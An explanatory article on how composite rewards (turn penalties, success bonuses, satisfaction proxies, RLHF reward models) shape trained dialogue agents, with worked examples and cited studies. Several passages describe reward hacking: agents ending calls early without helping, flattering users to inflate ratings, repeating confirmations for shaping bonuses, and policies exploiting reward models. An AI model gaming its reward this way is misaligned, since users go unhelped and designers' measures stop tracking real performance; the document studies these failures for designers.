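# How composite dialogue rewards produce unintended conversational roles and strategies

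## Dialogue agents, their rewards and how they are trained

A dialogue agent is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, by voice or in text. Some do one job, such as finding a restaurant or reading out bus times, while others, like today's chat assistants, will talk about whatever the user brings up. Since the late 1990s, researchers have trained many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out, receives a score for each attempt (the reward), and shifts towards whatever scored higher. For a conversation, this is usually a composite reward, which combines two or more separately measured terms, such as whether the user got what they came for, how long it took, and whether they seemed content. Each term may look sensible on its own, but training pushes the agent towards a high total, which it can reach through habits nobody asked for, such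 as hanging up early or taking charge of a conversation the user meant to lead.

### A conversation as a series of decisions

An agent that helps callers book a restaurant table keeps a record of where the call stands, called the state. It might record that the caller wants somewhere cheap, has not mentioned an area, and may have asked for Thai food. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) used a similar agent, a telephone system that could search about 150 restaurants in Cambridge by three attributes, including price and area. In the simpler systems covered by *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006), the state marks each piece of information (a "slot") as unknown, known or confirmed. Speech recognisers make errors, so many later systems store probabilities instead, such as 70 per cent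 Thai and 20 per cent Chinese.

The agent chooses an action based on the state, such as asking for the area, checking the type of food, offering a restaurant or saying goodbye. Su and colleagues' agent had 20 such actions to choose from. The agent learns a rule for choosing actions in training, called its policy. The caller then answers, which produces a new state, the agent receives a reward for that turn, and the cycle repeats. In mathematics, this set-up is called a Markov decision process.

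What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over the whole call:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first turn, r₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the value of later rewards. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) sets γ at 0.99, so a reward ten turns away counts for about 90 per cent of its original value. Because the agent tries to maximise the sum, it can learn to accept a small penalty now for a larger reward later. Asking "which part of town?" uses up a turn, but it may still increase the sum if it makes a suitable booking more likely.

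Q-learning, one of the simplest methods Schatzmann and colleagues describe for finding a good policy, keeps a running estimate of how much reward will follow from taking each action in each state. After each turn, it moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the best estimate for the next state. The agent makes many random moves early in training and later mostly chooses the actions with the highest estimates. Nobody tells it how to conduct a booking. This appeals to Schatzmann and colleagues because the designer can specify what counts as finishing well and leave the rest to trial and error. But the agent can also learn unwanted strategies this way, because nothing in the procedure prevents it from learning to hang up on difficult callers if that yields a higher total reward than helping them.

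### What goes into the reward

The most common ingredient is a turn penalty, a fixed amount that comes off for each turn of the conversation. Su and colleagues subtract 1 per turn "to promote speed". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking*, spell out the assumption behind it, which is that shorter dialogue is better. Against the penalty stands a success bonus, which the agent receives at the end if it completed the user's task. With the usual numbers, a call of T turns earns

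R = 20 × success − T

where "success" is 1 or 0. A six-turn call that ends well is worth 14, and a six-turn call that fails is worth −6. Both Su and colleagues and Casanueva and colleagues used this formula. When Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, looked across the field, they found that most work relied on a hand-set reward of the same general shape: a large payment for success, often a large deduction for failure, and a small charge per turn. The ratio between the numbers settles how many extra turns a better chance of success is worth.

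Success is harder to measure than it appears from the formula. Su and colleagues count a call as successful if the agent supplied everything the caller asked for about a restaurant that fits the caller's constraints. Checking this requires knowing the constraints. The researchers can give paid testers a goal in advance, but they found that testers departed from it at least 20 per cent of the time, and those calls counted as failures. With real callers, the researchers don't know the goal. They can ask callers afterwards whether the call went well, but such ratings turned out to be noisy, and many callers may not answer.

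So designers reach for a satisfaction proxy, a measurable stand-in for how content the user is: a rating, a thumbs-up, positive wording, continued use. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, put one in the place of the success bonus. Three experts had gone through 200 recorded calls to a bus information line and marked the quality of each call, turn by turn, from 1 to 5. A neural network learned to predict those marks from features such as the speech recogniser's confidence and whether the system had just repeated a question. The reward then became

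R = 5 × (rating − 1) − T

The top mark is worth 20 and the bottom mark 0, so the scale matches the older formula, and the turn penalty is unchanged. The network had no information about what the caller wanted, so it could be used on new tasks without anyone defining success for them, but the reward no longer included any direct check that the caller got the right bus.

### Practising on simulated users

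An agent that learns by trial and error needs a great many practice conversations, and recorded collections are too small to supply them. In 2006, Schatzmann and colleagues noted that one research group was working with on the order of 10⁸⁷ possible dialogue states, while a typical annotated collection held about a thousand conversations. A fixed collection also records only how callers replied to the old system, so it cannot show how they would have answered a move that system never made. Live callers could provide the missing data, but using them is slow and expensive, and an untrained agent makes so many mistakes that it soon drives them away.

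Researchers built user simulators, programs that play the user, so that an agent can practise over as many conversations as it needs. Kwan and colleagues describe two main designs. An agenda-based simulator draws a goal at random (a cheap Thai restaurant in the north, and its phone number), hides it from the agent, and follows fixed rules to work through a stack of things to state and ask. A data-driven simulator learns its replies from recorded conversations. Casanueva and colleagues used an agenda-based simulator with 26 adjustable parameters, such as how often the user repeats things. It drew new values for every dialogue, and a separate error model garbled the messages as a poor phone line would. Their main results come from agents that had practised on 4,000 dialogues. Because a simulator holds the user's goal, a program can also compute the success bonus exactly.

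An agent trained with a simulated user learns what works on the simulator. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much this matters for modern assistants. They trained copies of the same small language model by reinforcement learning and varied only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a person; the other was further trained on messages that real people had typed to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51 per cent of comparisons against the same model before this training, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more lifelike simulator won 58 per cent. Yet the first assistant's reward had risen during training. It had learned to score higher with the judges in conversations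 with an unusually cooperative and tidy user, and little of that improvement carried over to people.

Researchers now also train some user simulators by reinforcement learning with composite rewards. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) combines a score for sticking to the assigned task with a score for natural behaviour, because a simulator can easily get a high task score by packing every detail into its opening message, which makes it sound less natural.

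### From choosing moves to writing sentences

The booking agent is task-oriented, meaning it works to complete a definite job, and it chooses each move from a short list. In the systems of Casanueva and colleagues, the list held five general moves plus three for each slot (ask about it, confirm it, or offer a choice of values), a few dozen at most, and a separate component turned the chosen move into words. Designers can inspect such a list and block some moves, for instance booking a hotel before the caller has given dates. An open-domain agent generates the words itself. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024), the action is a whole string of text and the state is the entire dialogue so far.

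Success is also harder to define in open-ended conversation, because nobody can write down in advance what a good conversation about a novel must contain. Early researchers, including Li and colleagues in a 2016 study that Lang and colleagues call pioneering, wrote formulas for qualities such as coherence and how easy a remark is to answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with a model of human judgement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented the version that became standard, using GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text.

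They began by having about 40 contractors write good replies to sample prompts, and trained the model to imitate them. Next came comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the model produced between four and nine replies and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt with a reply and outputs a single number, r. Training fits the numbers so that the gap between two replies predicts the human choice:

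probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent. Finally, the language model, now the policy, wrote replies to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards replies with higher scores.

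One more term enters at this last stage. The reward model has learned from a limited sample of replies, and its numbers become unreliable for text unlike that sample. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that language models in RLHF often find such weak spots and produce text that scores very highly with the reward model and badly with human raters. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model that the policy started from. For a reply y to a prompt x, the policy receives

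r(x, y) − β × log(new probability of y ÷ old probability of y)

If training has made a reply 20 times more likely, the penalty is about 3β, where the designer chooses β. So this reward also has more than one term. But much of the weighing happens earlier, when a contractor compares replies and trades usefulness against tone, length and accuracy. The reward model is trained only on which reply the contractor preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents this sequence as the standard pipeline, alongside newer methods such as DPO, which train the language model directly on the comparisons.

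### One reply or the whole conversation

In the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply. The prompt may contain earlier turns of a chat, but the episode ends before the user reacts to the policy's reply. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this single-step set-up as common practice in the field. Lang and colleagues point out that it leaves undecided whether a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well should answer anyway or ask for details. A rater who sees only that one reply can hardly tell, because the value of asking depends on what the user says next.

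Multi-turn training scores the conversation as a whole. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) did this by having a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply, then grading the outcome. The grade adds a measure of task success to a score between 0 and 1 from a language model that judges how engaging the exchange was, then subtracts a penalty of up to 1 for the amount of text. These parts resemble the booking agent's reward: a success bonus, something close to a turn penalty, and a satisfaction proxy. Among 201 participants who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced time spent by 10.4 per cent. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses a satisfaction proxy alone, rewarding the assistant with the average rating over the turns of a simulated conversation.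 Whether an agent's reward covers one reply or many affects how far lessons from the old telephone systems apply to it.

### What counts as unintended

Dialogue agents go wrong for many reasons, only some of which concern the reward. Here, a behaviour is unintended when the reward favours it but the designers did not want it. *WeaSuL* (2021) gives a possible example, in which a small penalty on every turn may teach an agent to end conversations prematurely. The designers wanted short calls, but not calls that end before the caller has booked a table. When an agent earns a high reward by exploiting a gap between the reward and what the designers wanted, it is usually called reward hacking.

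In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write that maximising a wrong objective leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Better training therefore does not fix a faulty objective and may make its effects worse, whereas it should reduce problems caused by poor learning. This difference helps to tell the two apart. The results of Casanueva and colleagues include a clear case of poor learning. On their hardest task, helping a user choose a laptop, the trained agents succeeded in 35 to 69 per cent of dialogues on average, depending on the algorithm, while hand-written rules succeeded in 89 per cent. The rules also earned about twice the reward of the best trained agent (8.6 against 4.3), so the agents did worse because they failed to find behaviour that the reward already favoured, not because of the turn penalty.

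A language model can also acquire faults from its training text. Ouyang and colleagues list invented facts, toxic language and ignored instructions among the faults of models before RLHF, and attribute them to the original objective of predicting the next word on a web page. So if a chat assistant invents facts, its reward isn't necessarily the cause. It would help to know whether the fault became more common during reinforcement learning, and whether replies that contain it score higher than replies that do not. Faults are easier to trace in a booking agent that learns from scratch, because it has no earlier training.

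Simulated users make it harder to tell whether the reward or the data is at fault for an agent's behaviour. For example, an agent might learn to rush callers because its simulated callers never mind being rushed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of reward-hacking cases, attributes many of them to the way an objective interacts with the training environment. On that view, the rushing counts as unintended because the reward the agent received favoured it, even though training with real callers under the same formula might have produced more polite behaviour.

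## How turn penalties, success bonuses and satisfaction terms trade against one another

An agent can sometimes maximise a sensible-looking composite reward by saying goodbye to a caller without helping. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) proposed treating dialogue design as an optimisation problem, with a teaching example small enough to work through by hand.

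### Getting a date from a caller

The system in the example has one job, which is to obtain a day and a month. It has four actions: ask for the day, ask for the month, ask for both with an open question ("Which date?"), or say goodbye and submit the form as it stands. Its state consists of the values obtained so far. That makes 411 states: 366 complete dates, 31 days without a month, 12 months without a day, a start and an end. Levin and colleagues gave the system a cost to keep low instead of a reward to keep high, which comes to the same thing with the sign changed:

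C = Wi × interactions + We × errors + Wf × unfilled values

Wi is a turn penalty, because any move by the system counts as an interaction, including the goodbye. We is the penalty for each wrong value on the submitted form, and Wf is the penalty for each value left blank. Together, We and Wf serve the same purpose as a success bonus in other systems.

If the system says goodbye at once, it uses one interaction and leaves two blanks. If it asks the open question first, it uses two interactions and fills both values, but the speech recogniser may mishear. With a chance p2 of an error in each value, the expected number of errors is 2·p2. Asking for the day and the month separately takes three interactions, with a chance p1 of an error in each value. *Dialogue and Conversational Agents*, a draft textbook chapter that works through the same example, takes p2 to be the higher of the two error rates.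 The expected costs are:

- close at once: Wi + 2Wf
- one open question: 2Wi + 2·p2·We
- two separate questions: 3Wi + 2·p1·We

Comparing them in pairs shows when each is best. Separate questions beat the open question when p2 − p1 > Wi/(2We), meaning that the drop in errors pays for the extra turn. Closing at once beats the open question when p2 > (2Wf − Wi)/(2We), and it beats separate questions when p1 > (Wf − Wi)/We. (Both the textbook chapter and Barzilay (2004), in *Dialogue Systems*, print the first condition with the error rates swapped, which would favour separate questions only when they caused more errors.)

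Suppose an interaction costs 1, an error 5 and a blank 3. The expected costs then depend on how well the recogniser copes:

| p1 (separate questions) | p2 (open question) | Close at once | One open question | Two separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | **7** | 8 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 7 | 6 | **5** |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 7 | **4.5** | 5 |

On the poor line in the top row, the system does best to say goodbye without asking anything, however much it practises.

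Whether the early goodbye is also unintended depends on what happens to the form. If a clerk rings the caller back about blank fields, while a wrong date goes straight onto a ticket, then a blank does less harm than an error and the goodbye is reasonable. If nobody rings back, the designer has set Wf too low. A designer could also reverse this behaviour accidentally, just by tidying up the numbers. Raising the penalty for a blank from 3 to 3.6 brings the total penalty for closing at once to 8.2, and the system starts asking questions again.

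*Dialogue and Conversational Agents* defines the third term as the number of filled values, where it evidently means unfilled ones. Taken literally, this definition would penalize the system for every value it obtained, so saying goodbye immediately would be the best strategy at any error rate.

The same approach produced the behaviour its designers wanted on a larger problem, an air travel system. Barzilay describes a cost function that combined the length of the interaction, the number of records retrieved, the amount of data presented to the caller and a measure of success. After practising on a simulated user, the system learned to greet the caller, ask questions that narrowed the search, query the database, relax a constraint if nothing came back, then present the results and close. Levin and colleagues remark that several research groups had designed similar strategies by hand. The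 penalty for presenting data presumably explains the narrowing questions. Asking for a departure time, for example, adds a turn but shortens the list of flights the caller has to hear.

### The price of a turn

The formula that later became usual gives 20 for success and −1 per turn. If k more turns raise the chance of success by Δ, the expected reward changes by 20Δ − k, so the extra turns raise it only when Δ is greater than k/20, or 5 percentage points per turn. An agent that could raise a caller's chance of success from 60 to 85 per cent by asking six careful questions would therefore get a higher expected reward by not asking them, because six turns must add 30 points to break even.

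The same arithmetic determines whether an agent gives up. With n turns still to go and a chance p of success, the expected reward for continuing is 20p − n. If a caller's speech is hard to recognise, the call might need another eight turns and have a 30 per cent chance of success, which makes continuing worth −2. Saying goodbye reduces the reward by at most 1, so a well-trained agent that is free to end the call will do so.

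Designers can make an agent continue a conversation for longer by penalizing failure. In *An Asynchronous Updating Reinforcement Learning Framework for Task-Oriented Dialog System*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave 2 points for success and deducted 1 for failure, 0.05 per turn and a further 0.05 for unsuitable moves. Success is therefore worth 3 points more than failure, so an extra turn is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about 1.7 percentage points, and six extra turns if they raise it by 10. This reward justifies three times as many turns for the same improvement as a reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn. If ending the conversation early counts as failure, the penalty also discourages giving up.

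Zhang and colleagues' results show how this kind of calculation can rule out a turn penalty as the cause of a change in behaviour. In one version of the system, they trained all the parts at the same time. Reinforcement learning lowered its success rate from 75.7 to 71.0 per cent and shortened its successful calls from 7.4 turns to 5.9. The reward did not favour this change, although it looks like an agent rushing to save turns. The shorter calls added about 0.07 to the average reward, but the lost successes took away about 0.14, and the average fell from 1.19 to 1.11. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to the training method, because the component that tracks what the caller has said and the component that chooses moves disturb each other when both are changing. When they updated the two at different rates, with the same turn penalty, success rose to 84.1 per cent and calls went back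 to 7.4 turns.

### Discounting, and why only ratios matter

A discount factor also penalises longer dialogues. With γ at 0.99, a bonus loses about 1 per cent of its value for every turn of delay. A bonus of 20 therefore loses about 0.2 per turn, a modest addition to an explicit penalty of 1. The bonus of 2 that Zhang and colleagues used loses 0.02 per turn on top of an explicit penalty of 0.05, so discounting raises the effective penalty for a turn in a successful call by about 40 per cent. The list of penalties does not include this increase. To reproduce the trade-off between 20 and −1 by discounting alone, a designer would need a γ of about 0.95.

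Discounting multiplies the success bonus by a factor, while a turn penalty subtracts from it, so the two affect the incentive to end a dialogue early differently. If the only reward is a success bonus discounted at 0.99 per turn, six more turns reduce it to 94 per cent of its value, and raising the chance of success from 50 to 54 per cent is enough to justify them. A discounted bonus never drops below zero, so continuing with even a 5 per cent chance of success is better than ending the dialogue, whereas a turn penalty can make the expected return from continuing negative.

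When the reward includes a deduction for failure, discounting makes that deduction smaller the later the failure comes, so an agent gains a little by prolonging a call that is bound to fail. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the gain is about 0.01 per turn, too little to outweigh the turn penalty.

Multiplying every reward term by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, because it scales every policy's total equally. A success bonus of 20 with a turn penalty of −1 therefore expresses the same preferences as 1 with −0.05 or 200 with −10. A bonus of 20 can be judged large or small only relative to the turn penalty, and English and Heeman's work on conversational roles involves a weight ratio of this kind. Adding the same number to every turn's reward, by contrast, changes the turn penalty and therefore the ratio.

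### Hints that leave the best policy alone

Designers sometimes add a term only to help the agent learn faster, for instance a small payment for each detail the caller confirms. They would like such a hint to leave the best policy as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it does. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising that state is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

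F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Progress earns something, and slipping back costs as much as the progress had earned. Without discounting, a call that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ collects

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If all calls end in the same final state and its potential is zero, every call that starts from s₀ receives the same extra reward, −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies cannot change. Ng and colleagues also proved a kind of converse, that adding any other type of reward may make a worse policy rank first unless one knows more about the task.

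Klassen's lecture slides on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To help it learn, it also gets 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point per round trip. If the bonus came from a potential, a move back would lose an additional 3 points, and each round trip would lose 2. Klassen quotes a similar case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A booking agent rewarded for every confirmed detail could similarly keep asking the caller to confirm the same details.

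A turn penalty doesn't have this neutral form. A penalty of 1 per turn could come from a potential only if Φ fell by exactly 1 each turn. A three-turn call would then end 3 below its starting potential and a ten-turn call 10 below, but both calls end in the same closed state, which can have only one potential. A designer could restore neutrality by adding back all the penalties when the call ends, but then a short call would no longer score higher than a long one. A flat penalty would also be neutral in conversations that never ended, since every policy would incur it on every turn.

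A turn penalty is still reasonable when its purpose is to make calls shorter, but a designer can't add one merely to speed up training and expect the same final policy. A satisfaction proxy that gives reward on every turn acts as a bonus for length. If a contented user adds 0.5 per turn, for example, the agent gets more reward by keeping that user talking. Rewarding the change in satisfaction from one turn to the next avoids this, because without discounting the changes add up to the last rating minus the first, regardless of the number of turns.

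### Searching for better weights

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) report in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that designers seldom tuned the ratio of success bonus to turn penalty. They write that if the bonus is too large, the agent may irritate the caller with repeated requests, because extra turns matter little as long as the call eventually succeeds. If the bonus is too small, the agent offers unsuitable results before finding out what the caller needs.

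Training a separate agent for each candidate ratio of weights takes many practice calls. Ultes and colleagues instead trained one agent to handle any ratio. They recorded success and length as separate numbers, drew a random pair of weights for each practice call, and gave the agent those weights as an additional input. The agent could then learn to estimate the value of an action under any weighting, and the researchers could test it at nine settings, from 0.1 for success and 0.9 for length to the reverse. This took 3,000 practice calls per domain, compared with 9,000 for nine separately trained agents. All the callers were simulated, and the agent received the wrong meaning 15 per cent of the time.

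The six domains were televisions, laptops, and restaurants and hotels in Cambridge and San Francisco. In each, the success rate rose with the weight on success and then levelled off. The researchers used the curves for success and length to pick a weight by hand, near the start of the level stretch but not right at its edge. The success weights were 0.4 for Cambridge restaurants, 0.7 for laptops, and 0.6 for televisions and Cambridge hotels. The two San Francisco domains had weights of 0.6 and 0.7, though the paper's text and its results differ on which had which. The researchers then converted each weight into a success bonus against a turn penalty of 1 and trained ordinary agents on 4,000 calls. The table compares them with agents trained on the usual bonus of 20.

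| Domain | Chosen bonus | Success with 20 | Success with chosen bonus | Turns with 20 | Turns with chosen bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 47 | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Televisions | 30 | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
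| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 |

Success rose most for laptops, from 44.6 to 54.6 per cent. A laptop search can involve eleven constraints, whereas a Cambridge restaurant search involves three, so it makes sense that an agent needs more turns to find a laptop and that a penalty of 5 points per turn discourages it from taking them.

That can't be the whole explanation. The laptop agent trained on the old reward, 20 for success and −1 per turn, scored 20 × 0.446 − 7.5, or about 1.4. The agent trained with a bonus of 47 would have scored higher on that same reward, at 20 × 0.546 − 8.7, or about 2.2. The other four domains with higher success show the same pattern, though the difference for San Francisco restaurants is tiny. The original agents had evidently not found the best policy for their own reward, and the larger bonus seems to have made good behaviour easier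 to find within 4,000 calls. This is an inference from the published averages that Ultes and colleagues don't draw. If it is right, changing a weight can affect how well an agent learns as well as which behaviour the reward favours.

The choice of weights failed for Cambridge restaurants. The agent that handled all the weightings seemed to do well with a low weight on success, so Ultes and colleagues reduced the success bonus to 14. Success fell by 2.6 points, and calls became only 0.1 turns shorter. When they later trained a separate agent at each weight, the curve for this domain had a different shape, which showed that they had chosen wrongly. They suspect the error came from the function that carried experience over from one weighting to another. They suggest setting a minimum weight for success, which would have prevented the error.

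### What no choice of weights can reach

Some policies are never optimal under a weighted sum of success and turn count, whatever weights the designer chooses. For example, a hasty policy might take 1 turn and succeed in 20 per cent of calls, a moderate one might take 4 turns and succeed in 50 per cent, and a thorough one might take 6 turns and succeed in 90 per cent. With a success bonus B and a turn penalty c, the moderate policy beats the hasty one only if B is more than 10c, and beats the thorough one only if B is less than 5c. No bonus and penalty satisfy both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects the moderate policy, even though it is faster than the thorough policy and more successful than the hasty one.

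An agent that treated a random 40 per cent of callers hastily and the rest thoroughly would average 4 turns, the same as the moderate policy, and would succeed more often, in 62 per cent of calls. A defender of weighted sums can therefore argue that the moderate policy shouldn't score highest. But the mixture would give two callers in five almost no service. A designer who thinks every caller is owed a reasonable attempt can't express that by adjusting B and c, and would need a different kind of rule, such as a minimum standard for each call.

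### Leaving terms out

Some agents have managed without a composite reward. NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, received 1 if the caller completed the task and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for extra turns. *Dialogue Systems*, a 2003 MIT lecture, reports that real users completed 52 per cent of tasks in 311 calls where the system chose at random between the permitted moves, and 64 per cent in 124 later calls under the learned policy. The learned policy also avoided needless questions. In the lecture's example, it moved on without confirming the activity the caller had named when the recogniser's confidence in it was high.

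Liu, Ou and colleagues (2022) later compared a single-term reward with a composite one in *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture*. They built a dialogue system and a user simulator from the small language model GPT-2 and trained them by reinforcement learning in conversation with each other. The single-term reward was 1 for each turn of a successful conversation and 0 for each turn of a failed one. The composite added 0.1 for each request for information, subtracted 0.5 for each repetition and included the share of tasks completed. On 1,000 test goals, the system succeeded 83.0 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, 92.9 per cent after training with the single-term reward and 91.6 per cent after training with the composite.

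The plain reward scored 1.3 points higher over 1,000 simulated conversations, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The comparison also measured success, the only thing the plain reward targeted. A fuller test would count the repetitions that the composite was meant to discourage. Still, the additional terms did not visibly increase the number of completed tasks.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the range of the numbers explained the difference. In a third version, they used the σ function to squeeze the composite into the range from 0 to 1, and success dropped to 86.4 per cent. Squeezing changes the ratios between rewards, unlike the harmless multiplication described earlier. A composite score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 1 becomes 0.73, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.23 and even a poor turn gets a positive reward. This may be why the squeezed version did worse.

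### Adding satisfaction

A satisfaction term complicates the trade-off, as an invented example with three terms shows. Suppose an assistant's reward is

R = 10 × success − c × turns + w × rating

where the rating runs from 0 to 1, and suppose that it has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Turns | Chance of success | Average rating | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close at once | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 − c + 0.6w |
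| Clarify, then answer | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 − 3c + 0.5w |
| Flatter and keep talking | 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 − 6c + 0.9w |

The designer wants the assistant to clarify. Users in this example find the questions slightly tiresome and rate clarifying lowest of the three, although it helps them most. Closing earns more reward than clarifying when c is greater than 2 − 0.05w. Flattery earns more reward than clarifying when w is greater than 7.5 + 7.5c.

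With w at 10 and no turn penalty, flattery scores highest, with 12 points to 11 for clarifying. With a penalty of 1 per turn, clarifying scores highest, with 8 points to 7 for closing and 6 for flattery. With a penalty of 2, closing scores highest, with 6 points to 5 for clarifying. The turn penalty lowers flattery's score the most because flattery takes the most turns, six. The satisfaction term lowers the penalty at which closing scores highest, because users rate a quick goodbye slightly above being questioned.

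As the satisfaction weight w grows, the range of turn penalties that make clarifying the best strategy narrows. Without a satisfaction term, clarifying is best for any turn penalty below 2. At w = 10 the penalty must lie between about 0.33 and 1.5, and at w = 15 between 1 and 1.25. Above roughly w = 16.4, no turn penalty makes clarifying best. If a designer at w = 15 noticed the assistant flattering users and raised the turn penalty from 0.9 to 1.3, the change would skip the range where clarifying is best and make the assistant hang up instead.

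These figures depend on the invented ratings. If users rated clarifying 0.6 and closing 0.5, closing would earn the higher reward only when c exceeded 2 + 0.05w, so the satisfaction term would favor asking questions instead of discouraging it. The coefficient w is also a poor guide to how much the term affects a choice, so an audit has to measure the term's effective weight. In the original example, the ratings for closing and clarifying differ by 0.1 and those for flattery and clarifying by 0.4, so the same w has four times as much influence on the second choice.

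A larger success bonus widens the range of c and w for which clarifying beats closing. Doubling the bonus to 20 has the same effect on the choice of policy as halving both c and w. Without a success bonus, as in a system that can't measure whether it has helped, closing wins for every positive c and w because it is shorter and users rate it more highly.

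## What satisfaction measures reward

The flattering assistant example used invented ratings. In a real system, the designer has to get ratings from a proxy for satisfaction, and different proxies favour different behaviour.

### Ways to tell whether a user is content

The most direct way to measure satisfaction is to ask callers. A questionnaire at the end of a call can cover several things, such as whether the system understood the caller and whether the pace was right. But one score for a whole call doesn't show which turn annoyed the caller. A model can also be trained to predict ratings, as Ultes's network did for the bus information line, which removes the need to ask every caller. Its predictions can only be as good as the human ratings it learned from, and they may be wrong for other kinds of conversation.

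A program can also score the user's words or tone of voice for positive and negative feeling, known as sentiment. This gives a number for every turn and takes no effort from the user, but people are often polite when they are disappointed. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and emoji reactions, such as the hearts Meta has used in training, record a deliberate judgement of one reply, but most replies get neither. Continued use, such as a longer conversation or a return visit, is the easiest to count, but users also keep talking when they can't get an answer.

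An agent can raise some of these scores without the user's help. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) sorts 30 candidate measures for a chatbot on this basis. Some depend only on the agent's words, such as whether it asks a question or sounds cheerful. Others depend on the user's reply, such as whether the user laughs. A few compare the two, such as how closely the agent's reply resembles the user's message. An agent can presumably raise these by repeating what the user has just said.

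The researchers then checked the measures against users' thumbs ratings of individual replies. Users laughed more and wrote more positively after replies they had rated thumbs-up. Those replies did not come from longer conversations, which is a reason to doubt that conversation length is a sign of satisfaction, at least for a chatbot.

### Fitting the weights to a questionnaire

A designer who combines several of these measures has to weight them. PARADISE, a framework that Marilyn Walker and three colleagues published in 1997, estimates the weights from data. It assumes that satisfaction rises with task success and falls when the conversation is inefficient or of poor quality. Measures of inefficiency include elapsed time and the number of turns, while measures of poor quality include mishearings, interruptions and requests for help.

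The designer records a set of calls, logs these measures for each one and gives every caller a questionnaire. After putting the measures on a common scale, the designer runs a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict the questionnaire score:

satisfaction ≈ w₁ × success + w₂ × (first cost) + w₃ × (second cost) + …

The fitted equation leaves out measures that don't improve the prediction. It can score new calls without a questionnaire, so it can also serve as a reward.

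Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used it this way for ELVIS, a telephone system that read people their email. In the training phase, 73 people made three calls each, 219 in total, to find things like the time of a meeting in a message from Kim. ELVIS chose at random between different ways of conducting the call. Afterwards the callers answered questions about matters such as how easy it was to find a message and whether they would use the system again. Their answers gave a satisfaction score between 8 and 40. The regression produced

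performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

Recognition measures how much of the caller's meaning the system understood. Interruptions and rejections are each measured as a share of the utterances in a call, and a rejection means the system told the caller it hadn't understood. The four measures accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, and for about as much in calls that Walker did not use to fit the equation. The fitted equation includes neither the number of turns nor the elapsed time, so this reward has no turn penalty.

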